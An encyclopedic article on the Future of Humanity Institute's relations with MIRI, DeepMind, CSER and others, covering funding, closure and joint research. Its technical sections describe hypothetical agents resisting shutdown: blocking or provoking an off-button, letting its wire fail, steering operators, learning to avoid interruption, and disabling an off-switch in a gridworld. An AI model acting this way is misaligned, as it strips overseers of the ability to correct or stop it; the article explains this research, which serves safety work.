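# The Future of Humanity Institute's relations with DeepMind, MIRI, CSER and other safety organizations

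## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and how was it connected to other organizations?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-term prospects. Its central subject was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. From about 2011 it focused increasingly on artificial intelligence (AI), and on the danger that machines far more capable than people might escape human control. FHI never had more than about 40 staff, and it did much of its AI work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, DeepMind in London, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Some of the people it worked with belonged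 to two such organizations at once.

### History and funding

The institute's first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. According to Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of a book about people who work to prevent catastrophes, Bostrom won a small part of it, enough to pay a few people for three years. Oxford housed the new institute in its Faculty of Philosophy. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, was one of Bostrom's first hires and stayed to the end. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) counts only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. He admits that some of the early research was done to pay the bills. The institute's first big project was a European Union project on human enhancement,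 and the ethics of enhancement remained a main subject for several years.

AI became FHI's main focus more or less by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. It became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about what might follow if machines surpassed human intelligence. FHI held its first conference explicitly on AI in January 2011, and it hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. By the end of 2016 the institute had about 24 people, a third more than the year before, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. Sandberg puts the peak, just before the pandemic, at around 40 staff. The 24 included research associates, most of whom had their main jobs elsewhere, so the real growth was somewhat larger than the difference between the two figures.

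Growth on that scale required new funders, the most important of which was Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures is a related foundation. The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that funds research on AI risk.

| Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3m, then £1.2m | 2006–2012, 2012–2014 |
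| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m | 2013–2016 |
| Individual donors | £760,000 | before 2016 |
| Future of Life Institute (to FHI researchers) | $1.8m | 2015 |
| European Research Council | €2m | by 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | 2017 |
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | up to £13.3m | 2018 |

Most of these figures are Sandberg's, and they are not fully consistent. He divides FHI's income up to 2016 into 60% from Martin's school, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors, which add up to 100% without the European money. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) instead reports revenue and spending of about £1 million a year at that time, with most of the revenue coming from academic grants that were hard to predict. For that reason, £1 million of the 2017 grant went into reserves, so that FHI could promise people jobs before the next grant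 came through, and the rest was for junior staff.

In the same write-up, Open Philanthropy was unusually frank about FHI's weaknesses. It thought that a large share of the institute's best work came from Bostrom himself, that junior researchers got little guidance, and that FHI's command of machine learning was "somewhat limited". It listed FHI's technical collaboration with DeepMind among its reasons for funding the institute anyway.

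The 2018 gift was conditional, and about three times what Martin's school, Amlin and the individual donors had given combined. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes a donation of "up to" that sum, with £6 million committed at the start and further funds for recruiting staff. According to Open Philanthropy, the largest parts were for training young researchers and for keeping and attracting people in biosecurity and AI governance. In 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds. Sandberg says that a large part of the gift remained unspent, which makes £13.3 million an unreliable measure of FHI's size.

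Ough dates the freeze to late 2020 and reports that it was occasionally eased through negotiation, but by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI people blame the faculty. FHI's closing statement cites "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg describes a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

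FHI was also at fault. Sandberg concedes that it invested too little in its relations with the university, and Ough quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, who wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In 2023 Oxford also suspended Bostrom while it investigated a 1996 email in which he had called black people less intelligent than white people. That August it concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom told Ough that the university gave a lack of operational capacity as its reason for closing FHI, and denied that the email was a factor. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it has given little explanation of its own.

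### The other organizations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of FHI's partners and older than FHI itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI says it first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had decided that such AI would be dangerous unless someone first solved the alignment problem, which is how to make its goals fit human values. The institute took its present name in 2013, when, according to Open Philanthropy, its main activity changed from writing and public events to technical research. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development.

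DeepMind is the only partner that is a company and the only one that builds advanced AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and it is now Google DeepMind.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded at Cambridge University in 2012, is the partner whose subject is closest to FHI's. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* names its founders as the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2014, Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others started the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which gives research grants and organizes conferences and open letters on AI.

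AI Impacts is a project rather than an institute, and is much smaller. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014 to work out when and how advanced AI will arrive and what it will do. It is best known for its surveys of AI researchers. According to its website, its office is at MIRI, another of FHI's partners.

### The kinds of tie

The loosest formal link was the title of research associate, which FHI gave to people whose main job was usually elsewhere. Someone described as an "FHI researcher" may therefore have been paid by another organization. Grace held the title in 2016 while she led AI Impacts. The title cost little and gave a small institute access to expertise it could not hire, but it makes credit hard to assign. FHI's closing statement lists Grace's survey of AI experts among FHI's own key papers, and AI Impacts could equally list it as its own.

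Other people did substantial work for two organizations. Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped start CSER and became its founding executive director. Sandberg remembers him as the only person known to be able to work on the Oxford–Cambridge bus. Jan Leike kept his associate's title at FHI after he moved to DeepMind. Arrangements like these connect organizations more closely than a listing on a web page does, because the same person hears what both groups are planning, but they depend on employers being willing to tolerate them.

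Joint papers are the strongest evidence of cooperation, since they show that specific people worked together on a problem and agreed on what to publish. The best-known example is *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. FHI and CSER also held a four-day workshop in 2016 called Policies for Responsible AI Development. Workshops are weaker evidence, because they may lead to years of joint work or to none.

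Organizations could be connected through a shared funder even if they did no work together. Open Philanthropy, for example, funded both FHI and MIRI. A shared grant was a closer link, as when FHI won part of a Leverhulme Trust grant for a new Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Funders could also know the people they funded. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy, wrote a 2015 paper on refuges from global catastrophes that FHI lists among its key works. This connection does not make the grant a favor, and his write-up contains the sharpest criticism of FHI in any funder's document about it.

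Some groups started inside FHI and later left. The main one is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was then an FHI research associate, started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016. He came to FHI in 2017 to set up a Governance of AI Program. GovAI dates its founding to 2018 and counts both groups as its predecessors. It grew into FHI's largest team and became an independent nonprofit in 2021.

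Sandberg says that GovAI left Oxford to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration. GovAI's announcement at the time, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, says that the move came about because Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment there. The announcement also says that a nonprofit would have much lower administrative overhead, and that most of GovAI's members already worked outside Oxford. Both accounts can be true, but the announcement is better evidence of what prompted the move, and Sandberg doesn't mention the DeepMind job.

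The plan was for Dafoe to continue leading GovAI, jointly with someone else, while DeepMind employed him. In a comment on the announcement, a reader objected that an employee of an AI company would then be leading a group that studies how such companies should be regulated. GovAI's side replied that anyone with a clear conflict of interest would stand aside from the decision in question, and it later published a policy. This is a reasonable safeguard for a single publication, but it does less to protect the choice of what to study, where a conflict would be harder to spot. The objection applies to some degree to every close tie between a safety group and an AI company.

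### The evidence

Most of the available information about these relations comes from FHI. Its annual reviews, such as the one for 2016, record meetings, visitors, papers and grants soon after the event, and outsiders can check many of the entries because papers have author lists and funders publish their awards. The reviews also served to advertise the institute, and they contain little about collaborations that produced no results. Sandberg's final report looks back over 19 years, and he describes it as an oral history that "will not be unbiased, nor complete". He concedes that his list of topics may look like claiming credit and that FHI was not the only early actor on many of them. The report also contains small errors, such as dating FLI's Puerto Rico conference to 2015 in the text and to January 2016 in a caption.

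There is little independent evidence about FHI. Its staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's 2017 write-up before publication. Ough interviewed critics, including Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar who thinks much of the institute's research was of low quality. But his account of the closure relies mainly on FHI people, since the university sent him only a general statement and the chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment. Accounts of how AI Impacts began also differ. Ough says Grace started it with Owain Evans of FHI and others, while AI Impacts names Grace and Christiano and traces the project to an experiment in comparing charitable causes. The record is fairly good for dates, authors and sums of money. Where FHI or its friends say that it influenced another organization's thinking, one would want confirmation from that organization.

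### Reinforcement learning

Some of the joint papers deal with reinforcement learning, a way of training an AI system by trial and error. The system, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Designers often make later rewards count for a little less, so that the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the first reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The rule by which the agent chooses its next action is its policy. Training changes the policy so that actions that have led to high reward become more likely. The agent also has to explore by sometimes trying actions that look worse, because otherwise it could not correct a mistaken estimate of them.

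The reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want, and the agent learns from everything that affects the reward. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 6 points for a trip to the near aisle and 10 for a trip to the far one. After enough trips, it learns to go to the far aisle. A supervisor then starts stopping it on half of its trips there, because people are working in that aisle, and it earns nothing on those trips. The far aisle is now worth 5 points on average, so the robot learns to prefer the near one, although the supervisor only meant to stop it on certain occasions. A more capable agent might learn to keep out of the supervisor's reach. Orseau and Armstrong looked for conditions under which a person can repeatedly interrupt such an agent without it learning from the interruptions.

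## How close was FHI to MIRI and Eliezer Yudkowsky?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for a blog that began under FHI, spoke at FHI's conference and published with its director, but he was never on its staff. FHI and MIRI later published joint technical papers. They kept separate budgets and very different working methods throughout, and their supporters sometimes argued over which deserved the next donation.

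### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

The blog Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006. It covered systematic errors in human reasoning, such as overconfidence and wishful thinking, and how to correct them. A few dozen people contributed, but according to the blog's *About* page, most posts came from Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and an FHI research associate. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new sister site, LessWrong, which became the main online forum for people worried about advanced AI. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his own blog, where Katja Grace, later of AI Impacts, joined him for a time in 2012.

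Sandberg counts the blog as FHI outreach and calls it a seed for LessWrong. That is fair, but FHI's part in LessWrong itself was small. Kaj_Sotala (2011), in the LessWrong post *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, noted that both institutes claimed credit for the site and chose to credit Yudkowsky's. In the comments, Carl Shulman, who later wrote several papers with Bostrom, said FHI had mainly contributed an endorsement, a link and Hanson's writing on the earlier blog. FHI did not pay Hanson. It mostly contributed Oxford's name, which had some value for a group of amateurs writing about machine superintelligence in 2009.

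Yudkowsky had also appeared in more academic settings. In 2008 he spoke at an FHI conference on global catastrophic risks, which covered AI among other subjects. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited a book on these risks that year, and Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters, one on the biases that distort people's judgment of large risks and the other on AI.

He then wrote a chapter with Bostrom, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", for a Cambridge handbook. It starts with an ordinary case, a bank whose software turns down black mortgage applicants more often than white ones for reasons that nobody can find in the program. Bostrom and Yudkowsky then ask when a machine would deserve moral consideration. They argue that two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or on silicon. They turn to superintelligence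 only at the end. Agreeing on a text about the foundations of the subject was a closer tie than a conference invitation.

### Utility indifference and corrigibility

The most important technical idea to pass from FHI to MIRI was a proposal to stop an AI from resisting being switched off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at any hint of defection. This is a poor safeguard against a very capable AI, which could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no motive to interfere.

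Utility indifference adjusts the agent's utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if its operators leave it running and 2 if they press a button that shuts it down. It then gains 8 by blocking the button. Utility indifference adds 8 to the agent's utility whenever someone presses the button, so the agent expects 10 either way. The amount has to be exact, because with 7 the agent would still have a small reason to block the button, and with 9 it would have a reason to press the button itself or provoke its operators into pressing it.

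More generally, let N be the utility the agent expects if it keeps running, S the utility it expects if it shuts down, and p the probability that someone presses the button. Without compensation, the agent expects (1 − p)N + pS. If N is larger than S, it can raise this total by making p smaller. A compensation of N − S changes the total to

(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N.

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

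The same equation also shows the method's flaw. Because the total is just N, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the wire to the button is fraying. Repairing it would lower the agent's expected total from 10 to 9, so the agent lets the wire fail. For the same reason, it has no motive to put a working shutdown button into any new AI system it builds.

The agent may also find ways to raise N that its designers did not intend. Suppose running is worth 14 if a project is going well and 6 if it is going badly, and both are equally likely, so the average is 10. If the designers calculate N as the value of running *given that nobody presses the button*, the agent can gain by arranging for its operators to press the button only when the project is going badly. An unpressed button then means the project is going well, so N becomes 14, and the compensation rises to match.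 The agent now expects 4 more units, although the project is no better than before.

Armstrong took up the problem again with three MIRI researchers, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky. Their paper *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also pass the shutdown behavior on to any subsystems it creates and keep it when it modifies itself, which simple compensation fails to ensure.

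Some of the proposals were interesting, but Soares and colleagues concluded that none yet met all of their requirements, "leaving this simple problem in corrigibility wide-open". The problem is simple in that a shutdown button is about the easiest correction one could ask an AI to accept, much easier than letting people rewrite its goals. Researchers still start from the same requirements; Nayebi (2026), in a paper for a workshop on machine ethics, restates five of them from the 2015 paper before building on them.

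In this case, evidence of FHI's influence comes from outside FHI. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the corrigibility work, lists FHI's Armstrong as a co-author with MIRI's team, and the LessWrong wiki page *Utility Indifference* credits him with publishing on that earlier idea. MIRI also influenced FHI, since MIRI's researchers made corrigibility a named field of study.

Armstrong belonged to both institutes for a while. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) lists him under both FHI and MIRI. In it, he and Levinstein tried to define "low impact" well enough that a powerful AI held to it would leave the world mostly as it was, even if its goal was dangerous.

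His co-author Benjamin Levinstein, a philosopher at FHI until 2016, also wrote a paper with Soares, "Cheating Death in Damascus". In the story behind the title, a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting, having predicted the move. Under causal decision theory, people should choose the act with the best effects, but this leaves the man with no stable choice, because whichever city he settles on, the other looks safer. Levinstein and Soares defend functional decision theory, developed at MIRI, under which the man should treat Death's prediction as a product of the same reasoning that produces his own choice. Fleeing then gains him nothing, so he may as well stay and save the cost of the trip. The *Journal of Philosophy* published the paper in 2020, giving it more recognition from academic philosophers than MIRI's own reports usually got.

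### The grain of truth problem

In 2016 Jan Leike, an FHI research associate, and two MIRI research fellows, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein, published "A formal solution to the grain of truth problem". The problem comes from game theory. Two players play the same game repeatedly, and each tries to learn how the other plays. Each starts with a set of possible strategies for the other, gives every strategy a probability, and updates the probabilities after each round. A player can learn the other's actual strategy only if it had a probability above zero at the start, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

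It is hard to guarantee because the other player is learning too. Suppose each player considers only simple strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the other's last move. Each then works out the best response to the whole mixture, which is usually more complicated than any strategy in it, so each player ends up using a strategy the other had ruled out. Adding strategies to the set doesn't help by itself, because the best response also becomes more complicated. Even the set of all strategies a computer could follow is too small, since no computer could follow the best response to a mixture of all of them.

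Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a set that contains every strategy a computer could follow and also the best responses to mixtures of strategies in the set. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device from earlier MIRI work that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Such a program could create a paradox by asking whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then doing the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random in borderline cases. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules permit either answer when the probability is exactly half.

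They also proved that certain learning agents will come close to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. These agents repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act on it for a while. The result holds even if the agents don't know the rules of the game at first. These results are theoretical because a real computer can only approximate the oracle.

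In its review of the year, FHI listed the paper among its own advances and said that it resolved a longstanding open problem. The paper lists Leike under the Australian National University, where he had done his doctorate, and his two co-authors under MIRI. FHI's claim to it therefore rests on Leike's title at FHI, and the paper is better evidence of his tie to MIRI than of a project shared by the two institutes. Leike and Taylor returned to the problem in 2025, after FHI had closed, in a paper with Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, Leike's former supervisor.

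### The 2016 meetings

FHI and MIRI spent more time together in 2016 than one would guess from their joint papers. In May, ten members of MIRI flew from California to Oxford for a week-long workshop at FHI called The Control Problem in AI, a large visit for an institute of FHI's size. In May and June the two institutes also held a 22-day colloquium in Berkeley on making AI robust and beneficial. According to FHI, more than fifty people from 25 institutions attended, with about fifteen present on an average day, so most evidently came for only a few sessions. The colloquium served as much to introduce academic and industry researchers to the subject as to do joint research.

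### How suddenly would AI advance?

The best-known disagreement in this circle took place on Overcoming Bias in 2008, between its two main writers, Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that once an AI could improve its own design, each improvement would help it make the next, so a single project might go from unremarkable to far ahead of the rest of the world in weeks or even hours. Hanson thought that ability comes from many small advances, most of which spread through the economy by trade and copying, so no project would get that far ahead.

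Hanson also thought change could be fast. He estimated that the world economy had doubled about every thousand years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial one, and he thought the next era might bring doublings within weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such growth would happen inside one machine or across the whole economy. If Yudkowsky was right, the outcome would depend entirely on the goals of the first such AI, and its makers would have to get them right the first time. On Hanson's view, people would have more chances to correct mistakes, and laws and markets would still matter.

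Hanson spoke for himself in this dispute, not for FHI, and Bostrom was closer to Yudkowsky. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought it more likely that machines would go from human level to far beyond it within a few years at most than over several decades. Within FHI, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, posed a clearer challenge to MIRI's approach. According to Sandberg, Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* criticized AI safety research for concentrating on agents with goals of their own. Drexler argued that a collection of AI services could do much of the same work without some of the risks. The shutdown problem in the corrigibility paper arises because the machine has a goal it couldn't achieve if it were shut down, so the problem would matter less in a world of such services.

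### Which institute used money better?

FHI had to produce work that a university would recognize, while MIRI (still called the Singularity Institute in 2011) could choose its work freely. Donors who cared about AI risk wanted to know which arrangement produced more for their money. Kaj_Sotala compared the two organizations' output from 2008 to 2010, relying mainly on FHI's achievement report and the Singularity Institute's website.

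| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 3 books, 22 highlighted articles, 34 book chapters | 15 papers and other items |
| Citations by September 2011 | 59 for the 22 articles | 1 |
| Public reach | about 100 media appearances | over a million visitors to LessWrong |
| Income | about $711,000 (October 2008 to September 2009) | $628,000 (2009) |

Kaj_Sotala found FHI's record much more impressive overall but less focused on AI. The citation count makes FHI's record look stronger than it was, because 39 of the 59 citations went to one article on cognitive enhancement, a draft of which had been online since 2006. It also leaves out the Sequences, about a million words of essays by Yudkowsky, which may have been the Singularity Institute's main achievement. The figure for FHI's income is a rough estimate by a commenter, David Althaus, who doubled FHI's donations because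 FHI had said they made up about half of its budget.

Althaus also objected that several people at FHI did not seem to work on existential risk. One of his examples was Eric Mandelbaum, a recent postdoc, who had written about John Locke's answer to the question of whether a blind man who gained his sight could recognize shapes by looking. Kaj_Sotala quoted Bostrom's response to this kind of criticism from an earlier LessWrong thread. Bostrom blamed "the lack of unrestricted funds", which meant that FHI had to pursue academic grants that obliged it to do less relevant work. He added that it would be unfortunate if private donors then held that work against FHI. When someone asked how much of an unrestricted donation would go to research that the Singularity Institute's supporters considered relevant, he replied "a high fraction".

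Bostrom had an interest in the answer, but FHI's early finances support what he said about grants. His reply is less convincing about hiring. Shulman estimated that a postdoc cost about $200,000 for two years, and that FHI got one researcher as good as Sandberg or the philosopher Toby Ord for every two or three it hired. At that rate, finding each such researcher cost donors $400,000 to $600,000. With unrestricted money, FHI would not have needed to please grant committees, but it would still have struggled to hire academics who wanted to work on its questions.

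Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the Singularity Institute and wrote as lukeprog, thought the two organizations complemented each other. FHI brought credibility, peer-reviewed papers and books from Oxford University Press. The Singularity Institute could do "weird things" that drew new people to the subject, such as LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Another commenter, shokwave, noted that FHI had started with academic respect and moved toward existential risk, while the Singularity Institute was moving in the opposite direction. He suggested, half seriously, that the Singularity Institute hand its work on existential risk to FHI and keep the mathematics of safe AI.

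The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, split off its rationality training in 2012 and sold its annual conference and the "Singularity" name to the unrelated Singularity University. *The Singularity Wars*, a LessWrong post written soon afterward, welcomed the change and judged that FHI's work rivaled MIRI's and in some ways surpassed it. MIRI turned to technical research partly because FHI and others were by then doing the strategic and public work well.

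### MIRI after FHI

That division of labor ended in January 2024, three months before Oxford closed FHI, when MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”*, a LessWrong post published after the closure, described both the closure and MIRI's shift as losses and said that no place was left for broad research on humanity's future.

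In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore stop its development everywhere. Two months later, MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement that would ban the largest training runs and monitor the chips needed for them. As of 2026, MIRI still calls for a halt to development.

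## What did FHI and DeepMind do together?

FHI and DeepMind met every week for a time, wrote several technical papers together and shared a few researchers, two of whom went to work for DeepMind. Their best-known result is a proof that some learning agents will not start avoiding a person who keeps interrupting them.

### From a conference to weekly meetings

Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, soon after DeepMind was founded. Sandberg recalls that an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among the attendees. DeepMind's leaders therefore knew FHI's concerns about AI before Google bought the company and before the book made those concerns famous.

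By 2016, researchers from FHI and DeepMind were holding weekly meetings and monthly seminars on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London. At one seminar described in FHI's 2016 review, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented his work on models of agents, and FHI's Owain Evans led a discussion of a paper on AI safety from Stuart Russell's group. Meeting weekly was a closer tie than a workshop, and it let FHI hear regularly how people inside an AI company thought about safety.

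### The robot that stopped going outside

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, starts with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. On half its trips outside it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. Trips outside are therefore worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside.

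Simply deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training record introduces a new bias, because a robot that learns only from its dry trips will conclude that it never rains. Armstrong's earlier method, utility indifference, compensates an agent for a single interruption, whereas this robot is interrupted repeatedly while it is still learning.

Orseau and Armstrong chose to take over the agent's actions and leave its observations and rewards alone. To the learning algorithm, it then looks as if the agent itself had decided to stop. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

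- I(h), a number from 0 to 1, says whether to interrupt after the history h of everything the agent has done and observed. It might be 1 when an operator has pressed a button, or when the robot is at the edge of a cliff.
- θₜ, also from 0 to 1, limits the probability that the interruption takes effect at step t.
- πᴵᴺᵀ is the policy the agent follows during an interruption, such as standing still or backing away from the cliff.

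If π is the agent's own policy, the interruptible policy chooses action a with probability

INTθ(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h).

Suppose an operator has pressed the button, so I(h) = 1, and θₜ is 0.9. The agent then follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its usual policy with probability 0.1.

The robot ignores the button one time in ten because θ has to start below 1. If it always obeyed, and someone stopped it every time it reached the door, it would never learn what reward it could get outside. Orseau and Armstrong let θ rise toward 1 as the agent learns, for example as 1 − 1/log t. This rise is slow, so the agent would still ignore about 7% of button presses after a million steps.

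They call an agent safely interruptible if its policy does as well in the long run as the best policy would if nobody ever interrupted the agent again. Even if an operator has stopped the agent a thousand times, it should still plan as if it won't be stopped again.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. When the agent takes an action, it receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. It then moves its old estimate part of the way toward a new one, which is r plus the reward it expects from s′ onward, multiplied by the discount γ.

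| Method | New estimate | Next action a′ used in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | the best available action |
| Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | the action the agent actually takes, even during an interruption |
| Safe-Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | an action drawn from the agent's own policy |

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, and an operator makes it stop. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values the trip by the best next action, so its estimate for going outside stays at 1. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, which was worth 0. If the operator stops the robot on half its trips, Sarsa's estimate for going outside settles around 0.5, and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe-Sarsa, differs from Sarsa only in using the action the agent would have chosen itself, which restores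 the estimate to 1 once the agent has learned to carry boxes.

Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means it can learn the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including any interruptions.

To prove that taking interruptions into account can go wrong, Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states and a discount of 0.5. In the first state, action b pays 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action a pays 1 and leads to the second state. There a pays 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which pays 0. Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a, which is worth

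1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the same policy is worth at most

1 + (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.75,

even if nothing goes wrong after the second step. Taking b forever is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. An agent that allows for interruptions therefore never enters the second state. It may look well behaved, since nobody ever needs to interrupt it, but it has learned to stay out of the only place where anyone can. However long it trains, it remains 0.2 short of the best uninterrupted policy. Sarsa can end up in this position, and Q-learning does not.

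### An idealized agent, and the limits of the proof

The results for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite world in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. To get a result for a much wider class of worlds, Orseau and Armstrong used a theoretical agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had designed to learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The agent, which no real computer could run, goes through a list of all such environments, acts as if it were in the first one that fits its experience so far, and sometimes explores at random.

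Orseau and Armstrong made this agent explore more often. At the original rate, θ would have had to rise so slowly that the agent would still have ignored about 38% of interruptions after a million steps. With more exploration, θ can rise as it does for Q-learning, and they proved that the agent's average shortfall from the best uninterrupted policy shrinks to zero.

They offered the proof as a counterexample to the worry, which they trace partly to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. So an FHI researcher was disagreeing in print with FHI's director, though on a narrow point. The proof establishes that great intelligence doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption, but it is much weaker evidence about the agents that companies are likely to build.

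The paper also assumes that the designers have given the agent a correct reward function, and specifying one is a large part of the problem for advanced AI. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't limit how badly a robot might behave in its first month. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, could easily be made safe in the same way.

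Their approach also doesn't suit scheduled interruptions. If someone switches the robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down its crate beforehand, but an agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to. They thought this might need "a completely different solution".

### The "big red button"

By FHI's count, more than a hundred media articles mentioned the paper, and Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg pinned tweets about it. Many newspapers reported that Google had developed a "big red button" to stop dangerous AI. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this description misleading, because installing a kill switch is not technically difficult. The hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid the switch. Orseau and Armstrong had used the phrase "big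 red button" in their own abstract.

El Mhamdi and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL also found that safety for one agent doesn't carry over to several. In their example, two self-driving cars follow each other on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close behind that braking might cause a collision. Both cars are rewarded for going fast, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam no longer dares to brake. He still can, but not safely if there is snow on the road.

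This can happen even if each car uses a method that is safe for a single agent. The usual proofs assume that what happens next depends only on the current situation and the agent's own action. For Bob's car, it also depends on what Adam's car does, and interruptions change that.

El Mhamdi and colleagues offer two remedies. Each agent can observe what all the others do and learn the value of their combined actions, which takes a lot of computation when there are many agents. Alternatively, each agent can receive a signal whenever any agent is interrupted, and ignore what happened at that step. Ignoring interrupted steps biased the warehouse robot because the interruptions depended on the weather it met after going out. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid that bias by assuming that an interruption depends only on the situation and the agents' actions, not on the outcome.

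### DeepMind's off-switch test

DeepMind then tested the idea on working agents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid worlds, at most ten by ten cells, that each pose a different safety problem. In the off-switch world, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. Its path leads through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the end of the episode. The agent can take a longer route to step on a button that disables the interruption. The designers wanted it to leave the button alone, and judged it by a second score that it could not see.

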